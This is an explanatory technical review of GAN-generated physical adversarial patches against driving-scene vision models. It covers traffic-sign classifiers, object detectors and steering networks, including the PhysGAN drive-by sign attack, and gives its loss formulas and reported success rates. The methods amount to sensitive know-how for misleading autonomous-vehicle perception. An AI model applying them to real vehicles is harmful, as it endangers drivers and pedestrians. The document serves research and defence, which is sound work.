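# GAN-generated physical adversarial examples for driving scenes, and the cost of training models to resist them

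## What is a physical adversarial example, and why is a moving car a hard target?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong while a person still reads it correctly. Usually the input is a photograph. The attacker uses the model to compute slight changes to the pixel values that make a classifier mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly, although the two versions look the same to a person. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the method to the groups around Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, which independently found in 2013 that an attacker can compute these changes from the model's gradients, meaning how fast its output changes as each pixel changes.

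A physical adversarial example is a real object, such as a road sign or an advertising board, that an attacker has altered so that a vision system misinterprets the camera's image of it. Such an attack is harder to carry out than one that alters the image file, but Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, regard it as the more realistic threat because the attacker needs control only of objects around the system, not of its sensors or data.

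### The attacker's objective

Let $x$ be an image, $f$ the model and $\delta$ the alteration. In the form that Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, give, the attacker looks for the smallest $\delta$ such that

$$f(x+\delta) \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon .$$

Here $\epsilon$ caps the size of the alteration, and the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ sets how that size is measured: by the number of changed pixels ($L_0$), the overall Euclidean distance ($L_2$) or the largest change to any one pixel ($L_\infty$). This attack is untargeted because any wrong answer counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the model must give one particular wrong answer $t$, so the first condition becomes $f(x+\delta)=t$. Most methods replace the yes-or-no condition with a smoother objective and search for the $\delta$ that most increases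 the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its output is.

How well the search goes depends on the attacker's access to the model. A white-box attacker knows the whole target model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and read the outputs, but can also try a transfer attack, which means building the alteration against a substitute model and hoping that it works on the real one. Defenders study the white-box case because it is the worst case. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) gives a further reason to study it for cars, which is that an attacker could get a close approximation of the model by reverse engineering the vehicle. The paper tests only white-box attacks and leaves black-box ones as an open question.

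An adversarial patch changes only one small region, but the change can be as visible as the attacker likes. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) printed a sticker that works in any scene. When it was lying on a table, a classifier reported "toaster" with 99% confidence. People can see the sticker but have no reason to think it matters. Eykholt and colleagues also relied on people ignoring what they saw when they shaped their stop-sign stickers to look like graffiti.

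### From file to model

A print that fools a model has to keep its effect through a chain of changes, none of which the attacker fully controls.

A physical adversarial example starts as an image file, where each pixel can take any colour. A printer cannot reproduce all of these colours and reproduces the rest with some error. Many attacks therefore include a non-printability score, which penalises colours far from a list of printable ones. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured their own printer's colour range by printing and scanning a chart of 216 colours, then restricted the optimisation to that range. They studied vehicles photographed from the air, but the printing problem is the same. In simulation, the restriction raised the attack's net success on three of six conventional segmentation models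 (models that label every pixel) and lowered it on some other models.

On the street, light, weather and dirt alter the colours, and the viewing angle turns a rectangle into a skewed quadrilateral. In the early evidence, distance matters most. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) reports that most of the attacks it tested became much less effective when the camera's distance from the object varied.

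Part of the reason lies in the lens and sensor, which average away fine detail. Shrestha and colleagues put a number on it. If a print has $R$ texels (pixels of the design) across a width of $s$ metres, and one camera pixel covers $g$ metres of the surface, then each camera pixel spans

$$\rho = \frac{Rg}{s}$$

texels. Their two-metre decal with 256 texels, seen at 5.6 cm per pixel, gives $\rho \approx 7.2$. Detail finer than that blurs into a single value before any model receives it.

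The sensor's raw readings then go through an image signal processor. *Adversarial RAW* (2022) lists the usual steps, which include demosaicking (working out full colour values from the raw pixels), denoising, colour conversion and compression. Denoising can weaken a faint alteration because it looks much like noise. *All You Need is RAW* (2021) notes that in a hardware processor these steps are proprietary and not differentiable, so an attacker cannot simply run gradients back through them. Processing also varies between cameras. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021), the same altered raw image came out of different processors with different alterations in its final colours.

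The last step, preparing the image for the model, can also weaken the attack. When Eykholt and colleagues cropped each photograph around the sign by hand, one of their sticker designs made a US sign classifier output the wrong class they had chosen in every stationary test. With partly random crops, the success rate fell to 70%.

The loss across the chain is the digital-to-physical gap. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) made an early measurement of it with an office printer and a phone. They took the altered images that fooled the classifier as files and defined the destruction rate as the fraction it classified correctly after they were printed and photographed. On randomly chosen images, the rate ranged from 12.5% to about 90%. The lowest rate came from a crude one-step method that changes every pixel by the maximum allowed, here 16 on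 a scale of 0 to 255. The highest came from a method that takes many small steps towards the least likely class and leaves a much subtler pattern.

Kurakin and colleagues then applied single distortions by computer to see which ones destroyed the adversarial examples. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed under 5% of the examples for two of the three methods and under 20% for the third. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80–90% of those from the many-step methods. The print-and-photograph chain therefore removes mostly fine, faint structure, which helps explain why later physical attacks use bold, coarse patterns. The test conditions were also easy, since the photographs were of flat pages in normal indoor light, taken roughly straight on.

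The gap between simulated and physical results is sometimes hard to measure. Shrestha and colleagues detected no effect when they printed their decals and photographed them, but their test was too small to rule out a true success rate as high as 13.3%, which is above the 12.1% they found in simulation.

### What driving adds

Two further constraints come with the road.

A physical attacker can alter only an object in the scene, such as a roadside sign, whereas standard digital attacks spread their changes over the whole image, including the sky, the road and other cars. The sign may fill only a small part of the frame, and the background changes as the car moves. In one test scene from *PhysGAN* (Kong, Guo and colleagues, 2019), which attacks steering models with roadside signs, the sign grows from 21×22 to 41×49 pixels in a 455×256 frame, or from about 0.4% to 1.7% of the image. If the design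 were 256 texels wide, each pixel at the smaller size would average an area about twelve texels wide.

The other constraint is that one fixed print must work in many successive frames. Kong and colleagues call this the "one-to-many" challenge. In another of their scenes the sign grows from 51×51 pixels to 155×156 over 20 frames, about nine times the area, while the viewing angle shifts too. A pattern tuned to the last frame may be an unreadable smear in the first. Writing $x_i[s]$ for frame $i$ with the sign $s$ in place, and $y_i$ for the correct output, the attacker's problem becomes

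$$\max_{s} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_i[s]),\, y_i\big),$$

with a single $s$ for all $n$ frames. The answer is a compromise, and usually not the best sign for any one of them. (Expectation over transformation, or EOT, has the same shape, with random changes of angle, size and light in place of recorded frames.)

A car can also tolerate an occasional misclassified frame. Eykholt and colleagues expect a vehicle to classify perhaps every tenth frame and take a majority vote before acting, so fooling one frame would not be enough to change what the car does.

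A success rate from a single viewpoint is therefore a poor guide to risk. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, propose reporting a patch's operational envelope instead, meaning the set of viewpoints, distances and camera settings at which it works. They rebuild real scenes in 3D from photographs, fix a patch in place and move a virtual camera around it. Across 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes from Waymo's dataset, patches that worked from the original viewpoint often failed outside a narrow range. Yuan and Zhang also checked the easier and more common test of warping a flat picture of the patch and pasting it into an image. For close, slanting views, this test can give a high success rate even when the printed patch almost never works.

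### Two contests called "adversarial"

Several attacks on driving models make their signs with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two neural networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns an input, traditionally random noise, into an image. The discriminator estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that an image is real. Training alternates between the two, so the discriminator gets better at telling real images from generated ones, and the generator gets better at producing images that the discriminator rates as real. Attackers use GANs because the resulting signs can look like ordinary ones.

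With $a$ for a real image and $z$ for the noise, GAN training is the contest

$$\min_{G}\,\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{a}\big[\log D(a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big].$$

The discriminator $D$ maximises the value by scoring real images near 1 and generated images near 0. The generator $G$ minimises the same value by making images that $D$ scores near 1. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the ideal case, in which generated images end up distributed exactly like real ones and $D$ scores every image one half. The usual convergence guarantees do not apply to actual neural networks.

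That ideal outcome would be useless to an attacker, because a generator that perfectly reproduces ordinary signs produces signs that affect a car no differently from real ones. The formula does not include the target model, so an attack has to add a separate term that rewards the generator for causing errors in that model, whose weights stay fixed throughout.

Adversarial training is a different contest, and a defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

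$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the model under defence and $\Delta$ for the set of alterations it should withstand. The attack maximises: for each training image it looks for the allowed alteration that raises the loss most, a search known as the inner maximisation. The model minimises, adjusting its weights to bring that worst-case loss down.

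| | GAN training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Who minimises | the generator | the defended model |
| Who maximises | the discriminator | the attack |
| What they contest | how well the discriminator separates real from generated images | the model's loss on altered inputs |
| What one keeps afterwards | the generator, or a sign it made | the defended model |

The attacker's side changes places between the two: the generator is a minimiser, while the attack inside adversarial training is a maximiser.

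### What counts as an error

The models under attack do three different jobs, and the results come in units that do not convert into one another.

A steering model performs regression, which means it outputs a continuous quantity, here the angle of the wheel. Its error is therefore the distance from the correct angle, not a count of wrong classes. Kong and colleagues report the mean square error over the $n$ frames of a clip, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)^2$, and the largest error in any frame. A mean square error of 100, with angles in degrees, corresponds to a typical error of about 10 degrees. The largest error should be interpreted more cautiously because a single bad frame can produce it. They also report time-to-curb, which is how long the car would take to drive onto the edge of the road.

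Attacks on sign classifiers are measured by their success rate. Eykholt and colleagues photograph the clean and altered signs from the same distance and angle, and keep only the pairs in which the model classifies the clean sign correctly. The success rate is the share of those pairs in which the model classifies the altered sign as the attacker's chosen class. The rate depends heavily on the attacker's goal. A sticker on a coffee mug succeeded 71.4% of the time when the model had to output a chosen class, and 100% when any wrong class counted. The samples can also be small, as with a right-turn sign whose 73.33% success rate comes from 11 of 15 positions.

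An object detector locates and classifies objects, and returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. An attack can make an object disappear from the list or change its label. NIST calls detectors a harder target than image classifiers, because the attacker has to fool the classification in many boxes of different scales at once. A successful attack lowers the detector's AP50, the common measure of its average precision when a box counts as correct if its intersection with the true box is at least half of their union. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and AP50 averages it over confidence thresholds from strict to lenient.

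Part of such a fall may occur because any sheet of paper stuck on a vehicle hides some of it, whatever the pattern. Shrestha and colleagues compared each of their decals with a control of the same size and found that the presence of an applied object accounted for most of the raw success against detectors. All these measures also cover only the model's output. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection failed to change the vehicle's behavior once tracking, planning and control were running.

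## How do a generator and a discriminator make an adversarial patch?

*Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) presented AdvGAN, the GAN-based design that later patch attacks adapted.

The generator takes an image $x$ and outputs an alteration $G(x)$ for it. The altered image $x+G(x)$ goes both to the discriminator, which compares it with unaltered images, and to the target model $f$. The generator trains on the combined loss

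$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{GAN} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{hinge}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ measures how far the target model's output is from the wrong class the attacker chose. $\mathcal{L}_{GAN}$ is the usual GAN loss, with $x+G(x)$ as the generated image. $\mathcal{L}_{hinge}$ is the average of $\max(0, \|G(x)\|_2 - c)$, which is zero while the alteration is smaller than $c$ and grows once it exceeds $c$. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much realism and size matter relative to attack strength.

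The attacker uses the target model's gradients to train the generator, but doesn't need the model afterwards. Xiao and colleagues call this setting semi-whitebox. The trained generator can produce an alteration for any new image in a single pass. Producing 1,000 examples took under a hundredth of a second, excluding the time to train the generator, compared with more than three hours for an attack that optimises each image separately.

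Xiao and colleagues also attacked models that they could only query. They trained a substitute model to imitate the target, and kept retraining it on the target's outputs for the generator's latest images. Against one classifier of small colour photographs, the attack succeeded 78.5% of the time with this retraining and 10.3% without it. Keeping a model's weights secret is therefore weak protection if outsiders can send the model many images.

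One experiment tested AdvGAN with and without the discriminator's term on images of handwritten digits, with the same cap on the change to any pixel. The attack succeeded 98.3% of the time with the term and 91.1% without it. The term, which is meant to add realism, seems to have strengthened the attack as well, though this is a single comparison on a very simple dataset.

The evidence on realism is weaker than it looks. Workers compared 100 photographs with their altered versions and picked the altered one as more realistic in 49.4% of 500 choices, about what guessing would give. But no pixel had changed by more than 0.01, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1, and almost any change that small is hard to see, with or without a discriminator.

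### PS-GAN, step by step

AdvGAN spreads its changes over the whole image, and Xiao and colleagues tested it only on image files. *Perceptual-Sensitive GAN for Generating Adversarial Patches* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) confines the change to a small patch that someone could print and stick on a traffic sign. Its method, PS-GAN, relies on signs in many old cities already having scrawls and stickers on them.

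The generator starts from a seed patch, which for signs is an ordinary doodle from a public collection of drawings, and redraws it. It is a U-Net, a network that compresses an image into a coarse summary and then expands it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail around the compression. These shortcuts let the output keep the doodle's lines while its pixel values change.

Grad-CAM, a tool for explaining classifiers, then determines where the patch goes. It estimates how much each region of an image contributes to the score $y^c$ for a class $c$. A convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps $A^k$, grids that record where in the image the network has detected a given pattern. Grad-CAM gives each map a weight by averaging the gradient of the score over the map's $u \times v$ positions:

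$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{uv}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} .$$

The weighted sum of the maps, with negative values set to zero, is a heat map of the regions that support the class. PS-GAN puts the patch in a hot region. To check this choice, Liu and colleagues retrained the attack with the patch fixed at each of 64 positions and recorded how much distortion it needed to succeed half the time. The positions that needed the least distortion matched the hot regions.

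The patched image $\tilde{x}$ goes to the discriminator and the target model, as in AdvGAN. With $p$ for the seed patch and $y$ for the correct label, the objective is

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathcal{L}_{GAN} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{patch} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{adv},$$

where

$$\mathcal{L}_{GAN} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log D(p,x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log(1-D(p,\tilde{x}))\big],$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{patch} = \mathbb{E}\,\|G(p)-p\|_2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{adv} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log P_f(y \mid \tilde{x})\big].$$

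### Why the terms conflict

$\mathcal{L}_{patch}$ is smallest when the generator returns the doodle unchanged, but an unchanged doodle lowered the classifier's accuracy on the test signs only from 89.5% to 85.6%.

Minimizing $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ makes the patch look less like the doodle. The loss falls as the target model's probability for the correct label falls. Because a logarithm has no lower limit, the loss can keep falling even after the model has switched to a wrong label, so only the other loss terms limit how far the patch changes.

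$\mathcal{L}_{GAN}$ pushes the patch toward a different result than the other two terms do. The discriminator's real examples are signs with no patch on them, so according to the formula, the patch that would fool it best is one that blends completely into the sign, leaving even the doodle invisible. $\mathcal{L}_{patch}$ compares the patch only with its seed, so any match to the sign has to come from the discriminator, although Liu and colleagues credit $\mathcal{L}_{patch}$ with keeping the patch in harmony with its surroundings.

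Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner (2022), in *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection*, ran into this conflict when they adapted this kind of joint training to an object detector. They modelled their method on PS-GAN and on PhysGAN, the attack on steering models, and trained the GAN on photographs of flowers. The result depended on how they scheduled the generator's updates. With one update per step, the patches were badly distorted and did not affect detection of the objects around them. Adding a second update based on the detector's loss gave recognisable flowers but a weak attack. The third schedule, a single update at the end of each step, suppressed more of the detector's boxes, but the patches no longer looked like flowers.

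### Results on traffic signs

Liu and colleagues ran PS-GAN with a strict and a loose limit on how far the patch could depart from its seed. They compared it with two methods that optimise pixels directly, Brown and colleagues' patch and LaVAN. The patch covered about 1.5% of the image. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Patch on the image | Accuracy, traffic signs | Accuracy, everyday photographs |
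|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 87.6% |
| Unaltered seed patch | 85.6% | 67.6% |
| PS-GAN, strict limit | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| PS-GAN, loose limit | 1.5% | 4.7% |
| Brown and colleagues | 4.7% | 6.3% |
| LaVAN | 3.1% | 4.7% |

Under the strict limit, PS-GAN is weaker than both conventional patches. It matches or beats them only under the loose limit, when the doodle has visibly changed. On signs, a modest distortion produces most of the effect, and loosening the limit further lowers accuracy only from 12.5% to 1.5%. On the everyday photographs, the seed patch alone lowered accuracy by 20 points, so part of the damage there does not come from the generator.

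Patches made against one model also fooled other models. Liu and colleagues made patches against each of seven classifiers and tested them across all seven. Accuracy under attack ranged from 1.6% to 37.5%, though the seven were variants of only three architectures. Patches made against VGG16, a large network, cut a simpler network's accuracy to 1.6%, lower than the 12.5% from patches made against the simpler network itself.

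For the street test, Liu and colleagues photographed one "Speed Limit 20" sign from 1, 3 and 5 metres, at angles of up to 30 degrees. The classifier got 86.7% of the photographs right. With printed patches on the sign, it got 17.2% right, averaged over four patches. The effect is large, and it persisted when the patches were printed and photographed with a phone. But the test used only one sign and had no printed copy of the plain doodle as a control. The distances were also short. A car at 50 km/h covers five metres in under 0.4 seconds, so the test gives little evidence of how the patches perform at the range where a car would need to read the sign.

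The most obvious practical gain is speed. PS-GAN produced a sign patch in 0.106 seconds, against 61.2 seconds for the method of Brown and colleagues. This again excludes the generator's training, which took 250 passes through the data on a cluster of GPUs. Each patch saves about 61 seconds, so on equal hardware it takes about 59 patches to offset one hour of training. An attacker targeting one sign may do better with direct optimisation. The saving matters more to a defender who needs thousands of attacks to train a model on, a use Xiao and colleagues proposed for AdvGAN.

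### Realism to a person, and robustness on the street

Liu and colleagues judged the realism of their patches by eye. *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices* (Bai, Luo and Zhao, 2021) reports a study in which 102 respondents marked every image where they noticed a synthetic patch. They spotted PS-GAN's patches 89.9% of the time and the garish patches of Brown and colleagues 93.6% of the time, and they also marked 12.2% of unaltered photographs. The result suggests that adding a discriminator does not by itself make a patch inconspicuous, although drivers do not search signs for patches as these participants did, and Bai and colleagues were comparing PS-GAN with their own method.

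Their own method did much better, at 37.0%. Luo, Bai and Zhao (2020) first described it in a short paper, *Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image*. The method trains on only the picture that will carry the patch, using a chain of generator–discriminator pairs. The first pair works on a small, coarse version of the picture. Each later generator enlarges the previous patch and adds finer detail, while its discriminator compares the patched picture with the original at that scale. The patch gradually takes on the texture of its surroundings.

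In digital form, these patches fooled the target model 99.58% of the time, on the same pictures used to train the generators. Bai and colleagues then printed patches for five street signs and photographed them from one to four metres. Only 60 of the 162 photographs (37%) fooled the classifier, even though any wrong class counted as a success. PS-GAN's more noticeable patches did far better in their own street test. The classifiers and signs differ too much for a strict comparison, but looking realistic did not guarantee that a patch would work once printed and photographed.

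This is partly because $\mathcal{L}_{GAN}$ has no term for printing, distance or viewing angle. The discriminator receives only image files, so it does not penalise a pattern that blurs away at three metres. Bai and colleagues did add a non-printability score, but they trained each generator on a single photograph, taken from straight ahead at one metre. PS-GAN was trained on many photographs of many signs, which may have given its patches some robustness independent of the discriminator.

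### Searching a generator that already exists

In joint training, the generator has to learn to generate images and to make them adversarial at the same time. Hu, Kung and colleagues separated the two tasks in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021). They froze the weights of BigGAN, a large generator already trained on ordinary photographs, and searched for an input that makes it produce an adversarial patch. They targeted person detection, with the patch printed on a shirt.

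The generator turns a vector of numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$, and the space of all such vectors is its latent space. The search for a patch starts from a random $z$ and places $G(z)$ on the clothing of people in photographs. For each box it predicts, the detector then gives a probability that the box contains an object and a probability that the object is a person. The loss is the highest product of these two probabilities in each photograph, plus a small penalty for rough texture. Gradients pass back through the detector and the generator to $z$, and the search updates only $z$. It doesn't use the discriminator, but earlier training against the discriminator shaped the images the generator can produce.

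Realism depends on keeping $z$ close to the origin. During GAN training, the vectors came from a normal distribution centred on zero, so the generator had little or no training on vectors far from zero and may turn them into unrecognizable images. Hu and colleagues therefore keep every element of $z$ between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. Raising $\tau$ makes the attacks stronger but the images less natural.

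Each detector's output on the clean images served as its ground truth, so average precision without a patch would be 100%. A patch that looks like a dog cut this to 8.67% for the detector it was made against, while an unconstrained patch from earlier work cut it to 3.25% and a plain grey patch to 64.74%. On another detector, Faster R-CNN, the dog patch was hardly better than the grey one (59.97% against 61.54%). In one survey, most participants called the two example GAN patches natural. In a second survey, all participants called a real photograph of a dog natural, and 62.5% said the same of a generated one.

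Hu and colleagues argue that the trade-off between realism and strength is unavoidable. They reason that detectors train on huge collections of photographs and learn to ignore most natural variation, so a more natural patch is closer to what the detector already ignores. The argument is plausible, but their direct evidence is limited to five patches that ten people ranked for naturalness, with the less natural ones attacking better. AdvGAN's higher success rate with a discriminator seems to contradict the argument, but that experiment capped pixel changes equally with and without the discriminator, so it did not test the discriminator against an attack that was free to use any pattern.

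Restricting patches to natural images may also make them less robust in the physical world. When Hu and colleagues tested patches under a mix of rotation, shifts, creases, occlusion and blur, the detector's average precision was 63.37% for a patch trained without these distortions and 60.44% for one trained with them. They suspect that the latent space is too limited to contain a patch that withstands all these distortions. When a patch was printed on a shirt, the detector still found the wearer in 24–44% of frames, depending on the place. According to the *Supplemental Materials for Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021), it found a wearer who turned around outdoors 82% of the time. The supplement also reports a weaker attack in the undistorted case, with a mean average precision of 14.95% over three random starting points, compared with 8.67% in the main paper.

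The same kind of search can work without access to the detector's gradients. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) describes a method that tries batches of latent vectors and moves towards those that score best.

Pavlitskaya and colleagues compared two ways of attacking the detector YOLOv3, a frozen generator and joint training, using image files only. They placed one patch at a fixed position to suppress detection of every object nearby. The frozen BigGAN gave the most natural patches, but the comparison is uneven because their joint training used a much smaller GAN. The overall scores are almost no help in ranking the methods, because a plain black square cut mean average precision from 43.8% to 4.2%, about as far as any of the attacks did. Average precision for detecting people separates the methods better. It was 80.3% without a patch, 55.2% with the black square, 46.0% with joint training,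 between 32.0% and 41.8% with the frozen BigGAN, and 28.4% with a conventional, conspicuous patch.

### Replacing the discriminator

Hand-written rules might replace the discriminator if its job is to make the patch realistic. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) use this approach in *The Outline of Deception*. Their method, TSEP-Attack, keeps a U-Net generator but has no discriminator. They argue that the generator's and discriminator's gradients often conflict and make training slow and unstable. Their patch is a narrow ring around the sign's edge, which leaves the number or symbol in the middle uncovered. They also say that a GAN has too little freedom to balance stealth against attack strength when the patch's shape and position are fixed.

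TSEP-Attack replaces the discriminator with separate penalties for differences from the sign's colour, texture and frequency content. The texture penalties take full effect only once the colours nearly match, on the reasoning that people notice a difference in colour first. TSEP-Attack uses expectation over transformation (EOT) for physical robustness.

The attacks' best success rates as image files were 80–92% on four sign classifiers. Ji and colleagues then printed examples on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 to 1.5 metres. The prints succeeded 78.3% of the time against the classifier they were made for and 43–52% of the time against the other three, and success fell as distance grew. These rates may not hold on a road, because the researchers had chosen examples that transferred well as files and the prints were much smaller than real signs.

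Ji and colleagues' experiments do not show that dropping the discriminator helped, because none of the three attacks they compare TSEP-Attack with uses a GAN. The evidence for stealth is indirect. TSEP-Attack scored 0.929 on a standard index of structural similarity to the original image, where 1 means identical. The patch of Brown and colleagues scored higher, at 0.959, although people spot it almost every time. The score seems to depend more on how few pixels change than on how well the patch blends in. Ji and colleagues leave tests with human observers to future work.

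Other researchers keep a learned model of natural images but replace the GAN with a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in many small steps. Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023) took this approach in *Diffusion to Confusion* because earlier methods needed careful tuning to make a patch both stealthy and effective. *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) reports patches that look more natural than those from comparable methods and are competitive in strength, both as digital files and in print. Results on traffic signs are mixed. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes earlier diffusion-based patches as having limited effect under physical conditions. It reports much higher success for its own patches, which imitate advertising logos or graffiti,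 including against commercial driving systems.

Better image models have not removed the trade-off between realism and attack strength. Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026), in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, attacked systems that match images of the same person across cameras. They froze a diffusion model and trained a generator to shift its latent code, much as Hu and colleagues had shifted BigGAN's input. Against the model used in training, an unconstrained patch cut mean average precision from 90% to 0.4%, and a natural-looking one cut it to 5%. Against a model not used in training, the unconstrained patch still cut it from 72% to 0.4%, but the natural-looking one cut it only to 43%. Claudel and colleagues explain that requiring a patch to look realistic limits how much adversarial detail it can hold, and so how much of that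 detail carries over to an unknown model.

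## How can one roadside sign mislead a steering model through a whole drive-by?

PhysGAN, by Kong and colleagues, produces one printed advertisement meant to mislead a steering model in every frame as a car approaches, while still looking like the advertisement it replaces. The patches described so far had to work in only one picture at a time. Like AdvGAN and PS-GAN, PhysGAN trains a generator against a discriminator and a fixed target model, but it also gives the generator a video clip as input and uses a geometric step to place the sign correctly in each frame.

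### From a video clip to a sign

The clip consists of 20 frames of the approach to the original sign, stacked into one array with dimensions of height, width and time. An encoder made of the target model's own convolutional layers reduces this array to the features that the target model uses to compute its steering angle. The generator then turns these features into a single rectangular image, the new sign $S_{adv}$. The generator takes no random noise as input, so once trained, it always produces the same sign for the same clip.

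The attack uses an encoder because the steering angle depends on the whole frame, but the attacker controls only the sign. Kong and colleagues expect the attack to be much weaker without the encoder, but they don't report testing this. The closest evidence comes from FragGAN, a related design that takes the sign's surroundings into account. FragGAN clearly shifted the steering angle, whereas AdvGAN hardly moved it when Kong and colleagues confined its changes to the sign.

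The three target models were Cg23 and Rambo, both entries in a public Udacity competition, and NVIDIA's Dave-2. All three normally take one image at a time. Kong and colleagues rebuilt them to accept video and retrained them on 20-frame clips, so their results apply to these adapted versions.

The discriminator compares the new sign with the original, using the usual GAN loss $\mathcal{L}_{GAN}$. The "real" image is the advertisement the attacker wants to replace, so the generator does best on this term by copying it. PS-GAN also penalises the distance between the patch and its seed, but PhysGAN has no such penalty, so only the discriminator keeps the new sign close to the old one. Kong and colleagues call the results visually indistinguishable from the originals, based on their own inspection of the pictures.

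### Placing the sign in every frame

The generator's output is a flat rectangle, but a camera approaching from the side records a skewed quadrilateral whose shape changes from frame to frame. Perspective mapping converts one into the other. It sends a point $(u,v)$ on the sign to the point $(x,y)$ in the frame by

$$x = \frac{h_1u+h_2v+h_3}{h_7u+h_8v+1}, \qquad y = \frac{h_4u+h_5v+h_6}{h_7u+h_8v+1}.$$

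The shared denominator makes the far edge of the sign shorter than the near edge. The formula has eight unknowns, and each corner of the sign gives two equations, so the four corners determine the mapping. Kong and colleagues tracked the corners through each clip with video-editing software and computed a separate mapping for every frame.

The mapping is differentiable, so the attack can trace an error in the steering angle back through each frame to the sign's pixels. The corrections from all 20 frames apply to the same pixels.

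Perspective mapping accounts only for shape and size. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of projection to attack driving software in a simulator, but also varies the patch's colours and blurs it to match the camera's resolution. To account for lighting, PhysGAN mainly boosts contrast before printing.

### A loss that levels off

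To measure the attack's success, let $l$ be the distance between the angles the model outputs for the original clip and for the same clip with the new sign in place. It can be a mean square error or a mean absolute error. The attack loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{ADV} = \beta \exp\!\left(-\frac{l}{\beta}\right), \qquad \frac{d\mathcal{L}_{ADV}}{dl} = -\exp\!\left(-\frac{l}{\beta}\right).$$

The loss starts at $\beta$ when the sign has no effect and falls towards zero as the steering error $l$ grows. With $\beta = 10$, its slope shrinks from size 1 at $l=0$ to 0.37 at $l=10$ and 0.05 at $l=30$. Cases that are already badly wrong therefore have little effect on the update, and the generator gains more from those in which the model still steers nearly correctly. If the loss were simply $-l$, its slope would have size 1 everywhere, and the generator could keep lowering the loss by making the easy cases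 worse. The levelling-off also limits how far the attack can override realism, whereas PS-GAN's attack loss has no such floor.

The way $l$ is computed determines whether this evens out the frames of a drive-by. If the loss treats each frame separately, frames with large errors contribute almost nothing to the update, and the early frames, in which the sign is small, contribute more. However, Kong and colleagues define $l$ for a whole clip, so the factor $\exp(-l/\beta)$ scales all 20 frames equally. Within a clip, a mean square error even gives more weight to the frames whose errors are already large, because the derivative of $e^2$ is $2e$. If $l$ is a mean absolute error in degrees, $l=10$ means an average error of 10 degrees, but if it is a mean square error, $l=10$ means a typical error of only about 3.2 degrees.

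The full objective is

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathcal{L}_{GAN} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{ADV},$$

with $\lambda$ setting the weight of the attack. Training alternates between two phases. First the generator makes a sign and stays fixed while the discriminator learns to tell it from the original. Then the discriminator stays fixed, the generator makes a new sign, and the program maps it into every frame. The generator takes one step to lower $\mathcal{L}_{GAN}$ and another to lower $\mathcal{L}_{ADV}$. Taking two separate steps means that the balance depends on their order and size as well as on $\lambda$. The flower patches of Pavlitskaya and colleagues depended heavily on such scheduling.

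### Tests on recorded video

For the digital tests, Kong and colleagues took seven clips from three public driving datasets, four on straight roads and three on curves. The original signs were too blurred for anyone to judge a forgery, so the researchers replaced them with advertisements for McDonald's and the Apple Watch.

They compared PhysGAN with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a purely digital attack that changes every pixel of the frame in one step, in the direction that raises the model's loss. A restricted version, PhysFGSM, changes only the roadside sign, using a change computed from the middle frame of the clip. The table gives the mean square error in square degrees, averaged over the seven scenes.

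| Attack | Area changed | Dave-2 | Cg23 | Rambo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Whole frame | 161 | 145 | 164 |
| PhysGAN | Sign | 103 | 74 | 81 |
| PhysFGSM | Sign | 11 | 41 | 16 |
| Random noise | Sign | 3 | 5 | 3 |

In individual scenes, the root mean square steering error with PhysGAN's signs was between 6.5 and 12.2 degrees. Even in the scene where the sign never fills more than 1.7% of the frame, Dave-2's error was 10.3 degrees.

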